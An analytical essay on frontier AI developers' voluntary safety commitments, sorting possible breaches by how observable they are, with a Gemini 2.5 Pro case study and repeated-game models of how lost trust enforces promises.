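# Classifying AI developers' safety commitments by how observable their breaches are

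## What AI developers have promised and how lost trust could enforce it

Frontier AI developers, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 they have made a growing number of safety commitments, which are public promises to do or not do certain things so that these models do not cause serious harm. These include promises to test new models for dangerous abilities, to publish the findings, and to guard the model weights, the files of learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model.

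These promises were initially voluntary, and no regulator would fine a company for breaking one, but the company could lose the trust of the people and institutions it deals with. A developer breaches a promise when it does something the promise's wording rules out. If it openly rewrites the promise beforehand, that is a revision, not a breach, even if the change disappoints those who relied on the old wording.

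### Three sets of promises

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September (White House, 2023). The full text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), contains eight promises. One is to publish a report on every significant new public release, including the safety tests the company ran and the limitations it found. Another is to conduct red-teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A third is to limit access to unreleased model weights to staff whose jobs require it and to run a programme to detect insider threats.

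Promises about particular models cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which at the time included GPT-4 and Claude 2. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, observed that this focus was unusually explicit for a White House announcement. The phrase is also ambiguous. If "current" means July 2023, every leading model of 2026 is covered, but if the frontier moves with the industry, a developer in second place can argue that its new model was never covered.

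Another reason the standing of these promises is unclear in late 2026 is that the companies intended them to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, and no one is responsible for declaring when that has happened. California and the European Union now regulate some of the same issues, so a company could argue that some of its 2023 promises have lapsed. The arrangement also didn't include an inspector. Fortune (2023) noted that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account.

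The second set dates from May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen organisations signed, including the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, repeats the White House list almost item by item as "current best practices". Each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each promised to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

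That last promise is the strongest in any of the joint texts, but it leaves most of the judgement to the signatory, which sets the thresholds, with outside input, and assesses whether a model has crossed them. The signatory may also withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. A company that says nothing publicly about a risk assessment may therefore still be keeping its promise.

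The Seoul promises remain voluntary, and signatories have carried them out unevenly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counts four later signatories and twelve companies with a published framework. METR's undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu.

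Those frameworks form the third and most detailed set of promises. A safety framework is a developer's published policy for handling dangerous capabilities in its models. Usually, the developer describes a dangerous capability, tests how close a model comes to it, adds safeguards as the model gets closer, and holds the model back if the safeguards fall short. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison cover safeguards on deployment, but only nine contain conditions for halting a release and eight contain conditions for halting development.

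OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows this design. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. In biology, a model reaches "High" when it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. Meta, in a passage that METR quotes, promises to stop developing a model that reaches its critical risk threshold if the company cannot mitigate the danger.

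The promises in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) are more procedural. The company will publish a Risk Report, an overall assessment of the dangers its models pose, every three to six months. About once a year, it will commission an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. Another promise covers internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before public release. If Anthropic determines that such a model could pose certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Alongside the policy, Anthropic has a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

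Anthropic has also changed this policy repeatedly, publishing nine versions, five of them between February and July 2026. On 2 December 2026 it still listed the July version, 3.4, as the newest. The first version, from September 2023, included a promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that approach with one that separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It declines to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone, arguing that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some people would be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", but noted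 that the company had always been able to revise the policy. People who relied on the 2023 promise to pause were thus relying on something Anthropic could withdraw. Under the current rules it could do so without advance notice, since it need only publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

Legislators have since made part of this voluntary practice mandatory. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) responded by publishing a separate framework for the Californian and European rules. It kept the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in separate documents. Promises beyond the legal minimum still appear to depend on the company keeping its word.

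### Why a developer might keep its word

Some promises need no enforcement, because the developer would do the same thing without them. Companies already have a commercial reason to protect their model weights, which are among their most valuable assets, and the White House text accordingly has them treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property". But the level of security that makes commercial sense may be too low to stop a hostile state.

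Other promises cost money to keep. Thorough testing, for example, can delay a release while a rival gains customers. The standard explanation of why anyone keeps such promises is based on a game between two parties.

Suppose a hospital chain is considering a contract with an AI developer that has promised to test each model thoroughly before release. The hospital moves first, deciding whether to trust the developer and sign. If it declines, neither side gains anything. If it signs, the developer decides whether to run the tests in full or cut them short. Running them in full leaves both sides better off than no contract would. Cutting them short benefits the developer even more, because it reaches the market sooner, but leaves the hospital worse off than if it had never signed. An employee who takes a job, an investor who buys shares or a government that holds off on regulation is in much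 the same position, because each acts first and is then exposed to what the developer does.

If the game is played only once, the developer has nothing to gain from honesty after the hospital signs, so it would cut the tests short. The hospital can predict this and does not sign. Both end up without a contract that both would have preferred. The developer's promise makes no difference, because a developer that intends to break it can make it just as easily.

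Repeating the contract each year can make a breach unprofitable. Suppose the contract is worth 10 a year to the developer and cutting the tests short brings a one-time gain of 30 (the figures are invented). If the hospital responds to a breach by leaving for good, a dishonest developer collects 40 in the first year and nothing afterwards, while an honest one collects 10 every year. Their total earnings are equal after four years, and the honest developer is ahead from the fifth.

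This only works if the developer gives enough weight to those later years. A start-up that may run out of money in two years has little reason to protect income in the fifth. It also only works if neither side knows which round will be the last. In a known final round, the developer has no future trust to lose and breaks its promise, so the hospital, foreseeing this, refuses to sign. The developer then has no future contract to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A developer that expects one of its next few models to settle the competition for good may see itself as close to a final round, and the prospect of lost trust would then carry little weight.

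On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Such a pause puts sales at risk immediately, while any gain in trust comes later. The company may have acted out of concern for its reputation, concern about the models themselves, or both, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

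### Who can withdraw trust

Customers can withhold revenue, which is the most direct sanction, but many choose a model for its performance and price, and losing one subscriber costs the developer almost nothing. Customers also bear only a small part of the harm from some breaches, such as poor security for model weights, which doesn't make the product work any worse. Large business customers with legal liabilities of their own probably have the most reason to leave.

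Employees can withhold their labour, which matters because skilled researchers are hard to replace. They can also speak out, and they know more than any outsider about what happens inside the company. Anthropic promises to share each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees and not to use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Former employees are often among the critics. When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, Steven Adler, who had worked there on safety, objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. Fortune (2025) reported that Adler accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" but was happy overall to see the update. Adler was objecting to a revision, so a developer can lose some goodwill even when it changes its policy openly.

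Investors who lose trust in a developer can withhold capital or demand a lower price for shares. Anthropic had to disclose risks to its business before selling shares to the public. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its October 2026 filing that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, with "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" among the possible results. Anthropic also listed the possible loss of key staff. The filing is modest evidence that lost trust threatens developers, because companies must list such risks and the warning concerns safety incidents more than broken promises. Investors are also poorly suited to enforcing promises, because they share in the profit from any breach that goes unpunished.

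Governments can respond to lost trust by withholding contracts or by regulating. The same filing lists the Pentagon among its risk factors, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The White House presented the 2023 promises from the outset as a first step towards binding obligations, so a developer that lost the government's trust could expect a law to replace its voluntary promises.

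Rival developers are a less obvious fifth group, and they can withhold their own restraint. Anthropic aims to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too, so a rival that doesn't follow them could release Anthropic from some of its own commitments. This only works if each company has some way to see what the others do, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack that information.

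### What outsiders have to know first

No group on this list can punish a breach it never learns of. In the example above, the hospital leaves because it finds out about the shortened tests. If it never finds out, the developer collects 40 in the first year and 10 in every later year, and so profits from the breach. The threat of lost trust therefore depends on how easily outsiders can observe a breach. Breaches fall into three classes on this basis.

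A breach is checkable if anyone can establish it from public records, without the developer's help. For example, Anthropic set itself a six-month limit for publishing a successor to its *Risk Report* (2026), which appeared in August. If the company published no successor by the end of February 2027 and had not changed the rule beforehand, anyone could establish from the publication dates that it had missed the limit.

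Other breaches produce only a noisy signal, meaning public evidence that is more likely after a breach but can also appear when the developer has kept its promise. Suppose OpenAI releases a model above its "High" threshold, and within a week users trick it into giving detailed help with a biological weapon. OpenAI may have skimped on the safeguards it promised, or it may have built good ones that a determined attacker got past. Because of this second possibility, Anthropic does not guarantee its own safeguards against "continually adaptive attackers".

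A hidden breach normally leaves no public trace. Anthropic's first policy required the company to evaluate its models every three months, and in 2024 it finished one round three days late. No customer or regulator could have detected the delay, which Anthropic said posed minimal risk. The public knows about it because Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and published the result that October, along with a new policy that extended the interval to six months.

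## What makes a breach observable

Whether a breach is checkable, noisy or hidden depends on how likely outsiders are to see a given piece of evidence if the developer broke its promise, and how likely they are to see the same evidence if the developer kept it. The further apart these two probabilities are, the better outsiders can use the evidence to judge whether the promise was broken.

### Defining the three classes

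A public signal is anything outsiders can learn in a given period that may bear on a promise, such as a newly published document, a missing document, a leaked email or silence. A breach is checkable if none of the signals that can follow it can also appear when the developer has kept its promise, so outsiders can always tell which happened. A breach gives a noisy signal if some signals are more likely in one case than the other, but at least one can appear in both. It is hidden if every signal is equally likely in both cases, so nothing outsiders see should change their minds.

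In the simplest version there are only two possible signals in each period, a bad one and its absence. The detection rate, q, is the chance of the bad signal if the developer broke the promise, and the false-alarm rate, p, is the chance of it if the developer kept the promise. Suppose outsiders start by putting the probability of a breach at b. After a bad signal, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, raises or lowers that probability to

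bq / (bq + (1 − b)p)

The table applies the rule to outsiders who start at 10%. The values of q and p are invented.

| Class | q | p | Probability of a breach after a bad signal | Probability after no bad signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Noisy | 60% | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Hidden | 2% | 2% | 10% | 10% |

In the noisy case, the bad signal is three times as likely after a breach as after compliance. Outsiders who see it should still think the developer probably kept its word, because they had little reason to suspect a breach beforehand.

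The difference q − p measures how observable a breach is. Someone who initially thinks a breach is as likely as not, and guesses as well as the evidence allows, will be right about whether one occurred with probability (1 + q − p)/2. This probability is 100% in the checkable row, 70% in the noisy row and 50% in the hidden row. A smaller difference also weakens the deterrent against a breach.

Real cases rarely fit the hidden row exactly. An employee might leak an email that proves a breach, but if that happens after only one breach in fifty, outsiders will nearly always see the same silence they would see from an honest developer. Strictly speaking, q is then slightly above p and the signal is noisy, but for practical purposes the breach is hidden.

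A developer can also break the same promise in ways that fall into different classes. For example, a developer might promise to test a model before release and publish the results. If it publishes nothing, anyone can see that. If it publishes two vague paragraphs, it may have skipped the tests or may just be secretive. If it invents the results, the report may look like an honest one. The classes therefore apply to breaches, and how well outsiders can check a promise depends on the breach that is hardest to see.

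### Search, experience and credence goods

Since Phillip Nelson in 1970, economists have sorted goods by what buyers can learn about them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) explains that buyers can judge a search good, such as clothing, by inspecting it before they pay. They learn the quality of an experience good, such as wine, only by consuming it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase. Darby and Karni's typical example was repair services, according to *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006).

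Checkable breaches, noisy signals and hidden breaches correspond only roughly to search goods, experience goods and credence goods, because credence goods can fall into either of the last two classes. The match is closest for hidden breaches. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of a mechanic who replaces brake shoes too early. The new ones work just as they would have if the old ones had been faulty, so the driver can't tell an honest repair from a needless one. The same paper also gives the example of a wisdom tooth that hurts even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up. The toothache is a noisy signal, because it is some evidence of a careless dentist but not proof.

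The comparison also fails because a shopper inspects a coat before paying for it, while a hospital that relies on a developer's promise has to sign before it can discover even a checkable breach.

Using a model doesn't reveal much about whether its developer has breached a safety commitment. A hospital could use a model every day for years and learn nothing about how well the developer guards the weights.

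Research on credence goods gives some reason for concern about hidden breaches. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) models a market in which customers can't assess the service they need either before or after buying it, and finds no equilibrium without fraud. The result doesn't carry over directly to AI developers, since employees and governments sometimes see what customers can't, but it suggests that competition alone won't keep sellers honest about things that nobody can check.

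### Seeing, judging, sharing and proving

"Observable" has several senses, and the most basic is that people can see the conduct itself. Some acts are so overt that this takes no effort. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study by Harack, Trager and colleagues of how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements, leaves out agreements about such acts because they are "trivially" verifiable, and gives publishing a model as one example. It adds that an overt act can still hide a deception, as when a state secretly modifies the chips it promised before delivering them. Similarly, a developer could publish a safety report on time but with misleading results.

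A developer's conduct can be public while it remains unclear whether that conduct is a breach. In April 2025 OpenAI openly declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model", as Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. The only dispute was whether OpenAI's promises covered the model. Better monitoring cannot settle that kind of dispute, which requires more clearly worded commitments.

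Even when everyone recognises a breach, they may not know that everyone else has too. Game theorists say that a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Common knowledge matters when people are willing to punish a breach only as a group. An employee who would resign along with fifty colleagues may stay rather than resign alone. All fifty may have read the same news story about the breach, but until they talk to each other, none of them can count on the others to resign too.

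Finally, a breach can be observable without being provable in court. A restaurant owner and a chef may both know that the chef has become careless, although neither could prove it to a judge. Contract theorists call such conduct observable but not verifiable. A contract that depends on it is hard to enforce, but the owner can still decline to renew it. Customers who lose trust in a company can likewise leave without admissible evidence, so the threat of losing their trust can in principle enforce promises that courts can't.

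Courts can sometimes see more than the public, because a judge can order a company to hand over internal records. A breach may therefore be provable in court even if customers cannot detect it. Conversely, anyone can use public dates to show that a developer published a report late, but if the promise was voluntary, there may be no legal claim to bring.

### A test of five questions

Five questions sort most promises.

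1. Does the promise specify an act, a date and a trigger? The trigger is the event that makes the promise apply, such as the release of a new model. If any of these is missing, outsiders may see everything the developer does and still disagree about whether it broke its word.
2. Does the act, or the failure to act, leave a public trace? If it doesn't, the breach is hidden.
3. Does the same trace appear when the developer keeps the promise? If it never does, the breach is checkable. If it sometimes does, the signal is noisy. If it appears just as often, the breach is hidden after all.
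4. Do all those who could punish the developer see the trace? A breach that engineers inside the company can see may be hidden from customers, and then only the engineers can respond to it.
5. Does the trace appear without the developer's help? If outsiders depend on the developer to tell them, it can keep quiet about exactly the breaches that would cost it most.

Anthropic's six-month limit for publishing its next Risk Report does well on all five.

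The fifth question matches Harack and colleagues' distinction between unilateral verification, such as satellite imagery, and cooperative verification, in which the party under scrutiny takes part. They consider unilateral methods of limited use for rules about computation, because one state cannot reliably learn in detail what another is computing. Customers and journalists are in an even weaker position because they have no satellites or intelligence services.

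Even a developer that keeps a promise to refrain from something tends to have trouble proving it, because it is usually harder to show that something doesn't exist than to show that it does. A developer can demonstrate that it has a security team by introducing the team. To demonstrate that nobody in the company has ever used an unreleased model for a forbidden purpose, it would have to account for everything that everyone did with the model.

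### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, saying it beat rival models on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Within days, Google had offered it to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, according to TIME, but had published no report on safety tests. Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had promised three times to report publicly on its models: at the White House in 2023, under a G7 code of conduct later that year, and in Seoul in 2024. On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a model card would follow at the full launch. Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the release.

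Critics suspected several breaches, and the test sorts them differently.

| | No safety report at release | Testing unfinished at release | No access for UK testers before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act, date and trigger specified? | No date, and Google disputed that the model was fully released | "Before deploying", but not how much testing | Outside tests only "as appropriate" |
| Public trace? | Yes, two public dates | Yes, a thin model card | No |
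| Same trace if kept? | No, if the report was due at release | Sometimes | Yes |
| Seen by all punishers? | Yes | Yes, but few can interpret it | No, only by Google and the testers |
| Without Google's help? | Yes | Partly, since Google writes the card | No |
| Class | Checkable | Noisy | Hidden |

The suspicion that Google hadn't finished testing Gemini 2.5 Pro was based on how little its model card contained. The original version of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) listed red-teaming, both human and automated, and tests under Google's safety framework among the work the company had done, but gave no results for either. Its only numbers were five changes in automated safety scores relative to an older model, such as a 3.6% fall in violations of Google's text policies.

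Kahn and Nolan reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager" and offered two explanations. Google might not have finished its tests, or it might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until the model reached all users. The card would be the same in either case. A Google spokesperson had already said that the company tested the model internally before release.

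A fuller version of the card on 28 April contained the missing framework results. This made it more plausible that Google had been testing all along, but it didn't establish when the tests took place, because it came 34 days after the release. The published scores also changed. The 9 May version reported a 0.8% fall in violations on image prompts for the same March model, where the original card had given 4.2%. Google explained that it had improved its tests and that the new figures weren't comparable with the old ones, which is an ordinary reason but one that outsiders can't check.

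Outsiders had even less evidence of whether Google had given the new Gemini model to the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced models. Google had given the institute earlier generations of Gemini, but in April the company did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the institute had tested the new one. The updated card mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. Google did not tell TIME until late August, five months after the release, that it had shared the model with the institute after 25 March. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers.

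In the same exchange, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the company's models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. This would have been true whether UK AISI received the model a month before its release or a month after. Without the further admission about dates, readers would probably have assumed it was before.

Late access was not clearly a breach either. Under the Seoul text, signatories should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", including those by their home governments, and Google's home government is American. Four developers had made a more direct promise at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, where they agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had yet to give the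 British institute that access by late April 2024. The public again learned of the missing access through the press.

TIME's story accompanied PauseAI's open *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind. Volunteers from PauseAI, an activist group, had emailed members of parliament asking them to sign. Sixty British parliamentarians had signed by the time of publication, accusing the company of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. They asked the company to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to set a timeline for safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and say when they worked.

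Google, which had called a similar accusation "inaccurate" in April, denied the charge and said that it was fulfilling its public commitments and stood by its testing and reporting processes (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

Most of what the letter contained had been public since the spring. The letter mainly created common knowledge. Sixty politicians who might each have read about the delay separately could now see one another's names on it, and Google could see them too.

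Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety practices, objected that Google hadn't necessarily broken a promise. Neither the Seoul text nor the White House one requires the report to come out on the day of the release. Stein-Perlman also thought that the critics were wrong to focus on the release, because most of the risk comes from models in use inside the company, and on Google, because Meta and xAI published less.

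One reply was that people naturally take a promise to report to mean reporting in time for the information to be useful. A company that meant something else could have said "within two months". Another was that the delay mattered mainly because it suggested that the testing might not be finished either. Defenders of the letter also pointed to signatories' promise to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argues that Google explicitly broke this promise by not saying whether governments were involved, even when reporters asked. Stein-Perlman then agreed that, on balance, Google had not fully complied.

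Stein-Perlman is right that the promise states no deadline. But if it doesn't imply one either, no delay can ever break it, and it is hard to believe that the governments or the companies meant that. Google didn't use the missing deadline as its defense in April. Doshi said the full launch hadn't happened yet, which assumes that a report is due at launch. The most defensible conclusion is that anyone could check the delay, but calling it a breach depended on a reading of the promise that most people would share and Google could still contest. A stated deadline would have removed the argument, though one participant in the exchange feared that a release-day deadline would lead companies to rush their tests, and preferred to allow a month after release.

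### Promises that depend on a hidden trigger

Many of the most important promises, including the central ones in the safety frameworks, are conditional. The developer promises to add safeguards, or stop, if a model reaches a certain level of danger. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described this approach in 2023.

A conditional promise is easy to check when outsiders can see both the trigger and the response. One example is "If we release a model to the public, we will publish its test results the same day," although the company could claim the promise doesn't apply by calling the release an experiment. A breach is harder to observe when only the developer can see the trigger, such as a model crossing a capability threshold. If outsiders see no response, they can't tell whether the model crossed the threshold and the developer broke its promise, or the model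 never crossed it.

Suppose that one model in twenty crosses the threshold and that outsiders would always see the promised response. A developer that always keeps its promise will show no response for 95% of its models, and one that always ignores the threshold will never show one. If outsiders initially put the chance of facing the second kind of developer at 10%, a model without a response should raise their estimate only to about 10.5%, even though they would have seen any response.

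Even the developer can tell whether the trigger has been met only as well as its own tests allow. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, stresses that such tests are informative only if they measure what they are supposed to. That requires, among other things, proper elicitation, meaning a serious attempt to draw out everything the model can do. A half-hearted attempt gives a low score that looks the same as a safe model's.

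A developer that tests its own models for dangerous abilities has a conflict of interest. Finding a dangerous ability means it has to pay for safeguards or delay a release, so it has a reason to find too few.

In the May version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google reported that the model had not reached any of its critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without safeguards. But the model had reached an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, an early warning that Google sets well below the critical level. Google said it was putting a response plan in place, which included testing models more often and speeding up work on safeguards.

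This is roughly how a conditional promise should work, and Google deserves some credit for publishing a result it could have kept private. But outsiders had to take nearly all of it on trust. Google reported that the March version had solved 11 of 28 medium-difficulty hacking challenges and 4 of 12 hard ones, but it had also chosen the challenges, run the tests and set the internal threshold for comparison. Outsiders couldn't easily see the response either, because more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards happen inside the company. If Google had never raised the alarm, or had raised it and then done nothing, the public would probably not have noticed.

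Once a model is released, outsiders can run their own tests, which give them noisy evidence about some triggers. They can't test an unreleased model, and a released model's safeguards may block the tests that would show what it can do. The Seoul text, in AGORA's copy, states that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but it doesn't specify who should be able to make that assessment.

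## How the quality of the signal limits enforcement in a repeated game

The threat of losing trust gives a developer a reason to keep a promise only if breaking the promise makes that loss more likely. A single formula gives the largest temptation this threat can overcome, whether breaches are checkable, noisy or hidden.

### The enforcement condition

Suppose a developer earns v in each period that outsiders trust it, and nothing once they stop. In each period it either keeps its promise or breaks it for an extra gain of g. Outsiders see only whether a bad signal appears, and the first one ends their trust for good. As before, q is the chance of a bad signal after a breach and p is the chance of a false alarm. The developer multiplies next period's earnings by a discount factor δ, which lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for a more patient developer.

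Let V be the value, counted from today, of being trusted and keeping the promise in every period. The developer earns v today. With probability 1 − p there is no false alarm, and it enters the next period with the same prospects as now, so V = v + δ(1 − p)V. Solving for V gives

V = v / (1 − δ(1 − p))

If the developer breaks its promise today and keeps it from tomorrow, it earns v + g at once but has only a 1 − q chance of still being trusted next period. That course is worth v + g + δ(1 − q)V. Keeping the promise is at least as good when

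g ≤ δ(q − p)V

The right-hand side is the expected loss from a breach. A breach raises the risk of losing trust by q − p, trust is worth V, and the loss comes one period after the gain. A developer that plans a breach in every period faces the same limit, so checking a single breach is enough.

All the figures in the table are invented. They assume a δ of 0.9 and set v at 1, so a gain of 1 equals what a developer earns in one period while it is trusted.

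| Signal | p | q | V | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detection | 0 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Noisy | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5.26 | 1.42 |
| Weaker noisy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5.26 | 0.47 |
| Rare leak, no false alarms | 0 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.45 |
| Hidden | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.26 | 0 |

In the hospital example, cutting the tests short brought in three times the contract's yearly value. Perfect detection easily deters a breach with a gain that large, but the stronger noisy signal only deters breaches with gains less than half that size, even though a bad signal is four times as likely after a breach as after compliance.

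For a hidden breach the limit is zero, and raising v doesn't help, because an honest developer is just as likely as a dishonest one to face customers' reaction to a bad signal, however harsh that reaction is.

The rare leak deters about as much as the weaker noisy signal, but only at this discount factor. If δ rises to 0.99, the limit rises to 4.95 for the rare leak but only to 0.91 for the weaker noisy signal. Without false alarms, an honest developer keeps its customers indefinitely, so a more patient developer has more to lose. With a false alarm in one period out of ten, even an honest developer can expect to lose its customers after about ten periods, so patience adds little to what it has to lose. As δ approaches 1, the limit for a noisy signal approaches v(q − p)/p, which is 3 for the stronger signal and 1 for the weaker one. Under this rule, the stronger noisy signal could never deter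 the breach in the hospital example, however patient the developer.

Rare but conclusive evidence, such as a leaked internal email, may therefore deter a patient developer better than frequent but ambiguous evidence. This advantage depends on having almost no false alarms. If forged or misleading leaks also appeared in one period in a hundred, whatever the developer did, p would be 0.01 and q would be 0.06. At a δ of 0.99, the limit would then drop from 4.95 to 2.49.

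### What false alarms cost an honest developer

A false-alarm rate of 10% cuts V, the value of being trusted, from 10 to 5.26. A developer that never breaks its word therefore loses almost half of that value to false alarms.

Outsiders could instead withdraw their trust for only five periods after a bad signal. The value of being trusted then becomes v / (1 − δ(1 − p) − pδ⁶), which is 7.31 for the stronger noisy signal. But a dishonest developer gets its customers back too, so after a bad signal it loses only V − δ⁵V instead of V. The largest gain that outsiders can deter falls from 1.42 to 0.81.

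| Length of punishment | V | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 9.17 | 0.25 |
| 5 periods | 7.31 | 0.81 |
| 10 periods | 6.30 | 1.11 |
| Permanent | 5.26 | 1.42 |

The sensible choice is the shortest punishment that still deters the breach. Even with this punishment, false alarms reduce an honest developer's earnings by an average of pg/(q − p) per period. Deterring a breach with a gain of g = 0.4 lowers those earnings by about 13% under the stronger noisy signal and 40% under the weaker one. The formula doesn't include the discount factor, so a more patient developer suffers the same average loss.

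### Punishing a developer that everyone believes

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out this trade-off for a cartel. Its members agree to restrict output and keep prices high, but none can see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls if someone cheats and also if demand is weak. They therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all go back to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then resume the agreement. The formula for five-period punishments is a special case of Green and Porter's, in which a punished firm earns nothing.

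In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats. Each firm can work out that the others had no reason to, so when the price drops, they all know that weak demand caused it. They start the price war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, every firm would want to overproduce. Once a firm expects its rivals to compete, it also does best by competing.

Some evidence suggests that real cartels have behaved this way. Green and Porter cite Porter's statistical study of an American rail freight cartel in the 1880s. The study's estimates roughly match an example in which a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks. Green and Porter admit their assumptions are restrictive. The industry must be stable, its members must watch the same noisy price, and they must have no way to punish one firm without punishing all of them.

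To enforce an AI developer's promise to build safeguards, customers would have to leave for a while whenever users tricked its model into giving dangerous help, even if they believed the developer had kept its promise. If they stayed whenever they believed the developer, it could stop building good safeguards without losing them.

A hospital might still have a selfish reason to leave. A developer that has lost its customers' trust has little left to protect, so it may well cut its tests short during the punishment, and a hospital that expects this is right not to sign. But this reason applies only to breaches that hurt the hospital. If it left over poor security for model weights, it would lose a useful product and gain nothing. The formula assumes that outsiders will carry out their threat, and that assumption looks weak for promises of this kind, even if the signal is good.

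### What better evidence and more patience can achieve

Green and Porter studied one simple kind of punishment. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990) found a way to analyze all punishments based on public signals together. Levin (2006), in *Repeated Games II*, explains the method by comparing it to how an employer motivates a worker. Instead of paying a bonus, the parties reward a good signal with a better future and punish a bad one with a worse future. They must be willing to carry out each of those futures, which is supported by further promised futures of the same kind. The enforcement condition has just two futures, worth V after a clean period and zero after a bad signal.

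This approach shows why noisy signals always reduce what honest developers earn. Suppose an honest developer could earn v in every period forever. Outsiders would then have to keep trusting it after every signal an honest developer might produce, including bad ones. If a dishonest developer can produce only those same signals, it never loses anything by cheating. Deterring cheating therefore requires honest developers to sometimes earn less than v, and better rules can reduce this loss but not eliminate it.

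Kandori (1992) showed in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* that if the signal improves, the parties can sustain every outcome they could sustain before, and possibly more. One signal is better than another, in the strict sense defined by the statistician David Blackwell, if adding random noise to it could reproduce the other. For example, outsiders could turn the stronger noisy signal in the first table into the weaker one by randomly ignoring 60% of the alarms and adding an alarm in one-fifteenth of the quiet periods.

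Many pairs of signals can't be ranked in this way. Adding noise can't turn the rare leak into the weaker noisy signal or the reverse, so their order in the enforcement calculation depends on the developer's patience. Publishing more information about a developer always helps in Kandori's sense if outsiders keep all the evidence they had before, but replacing one kind of evidence with another may not help.

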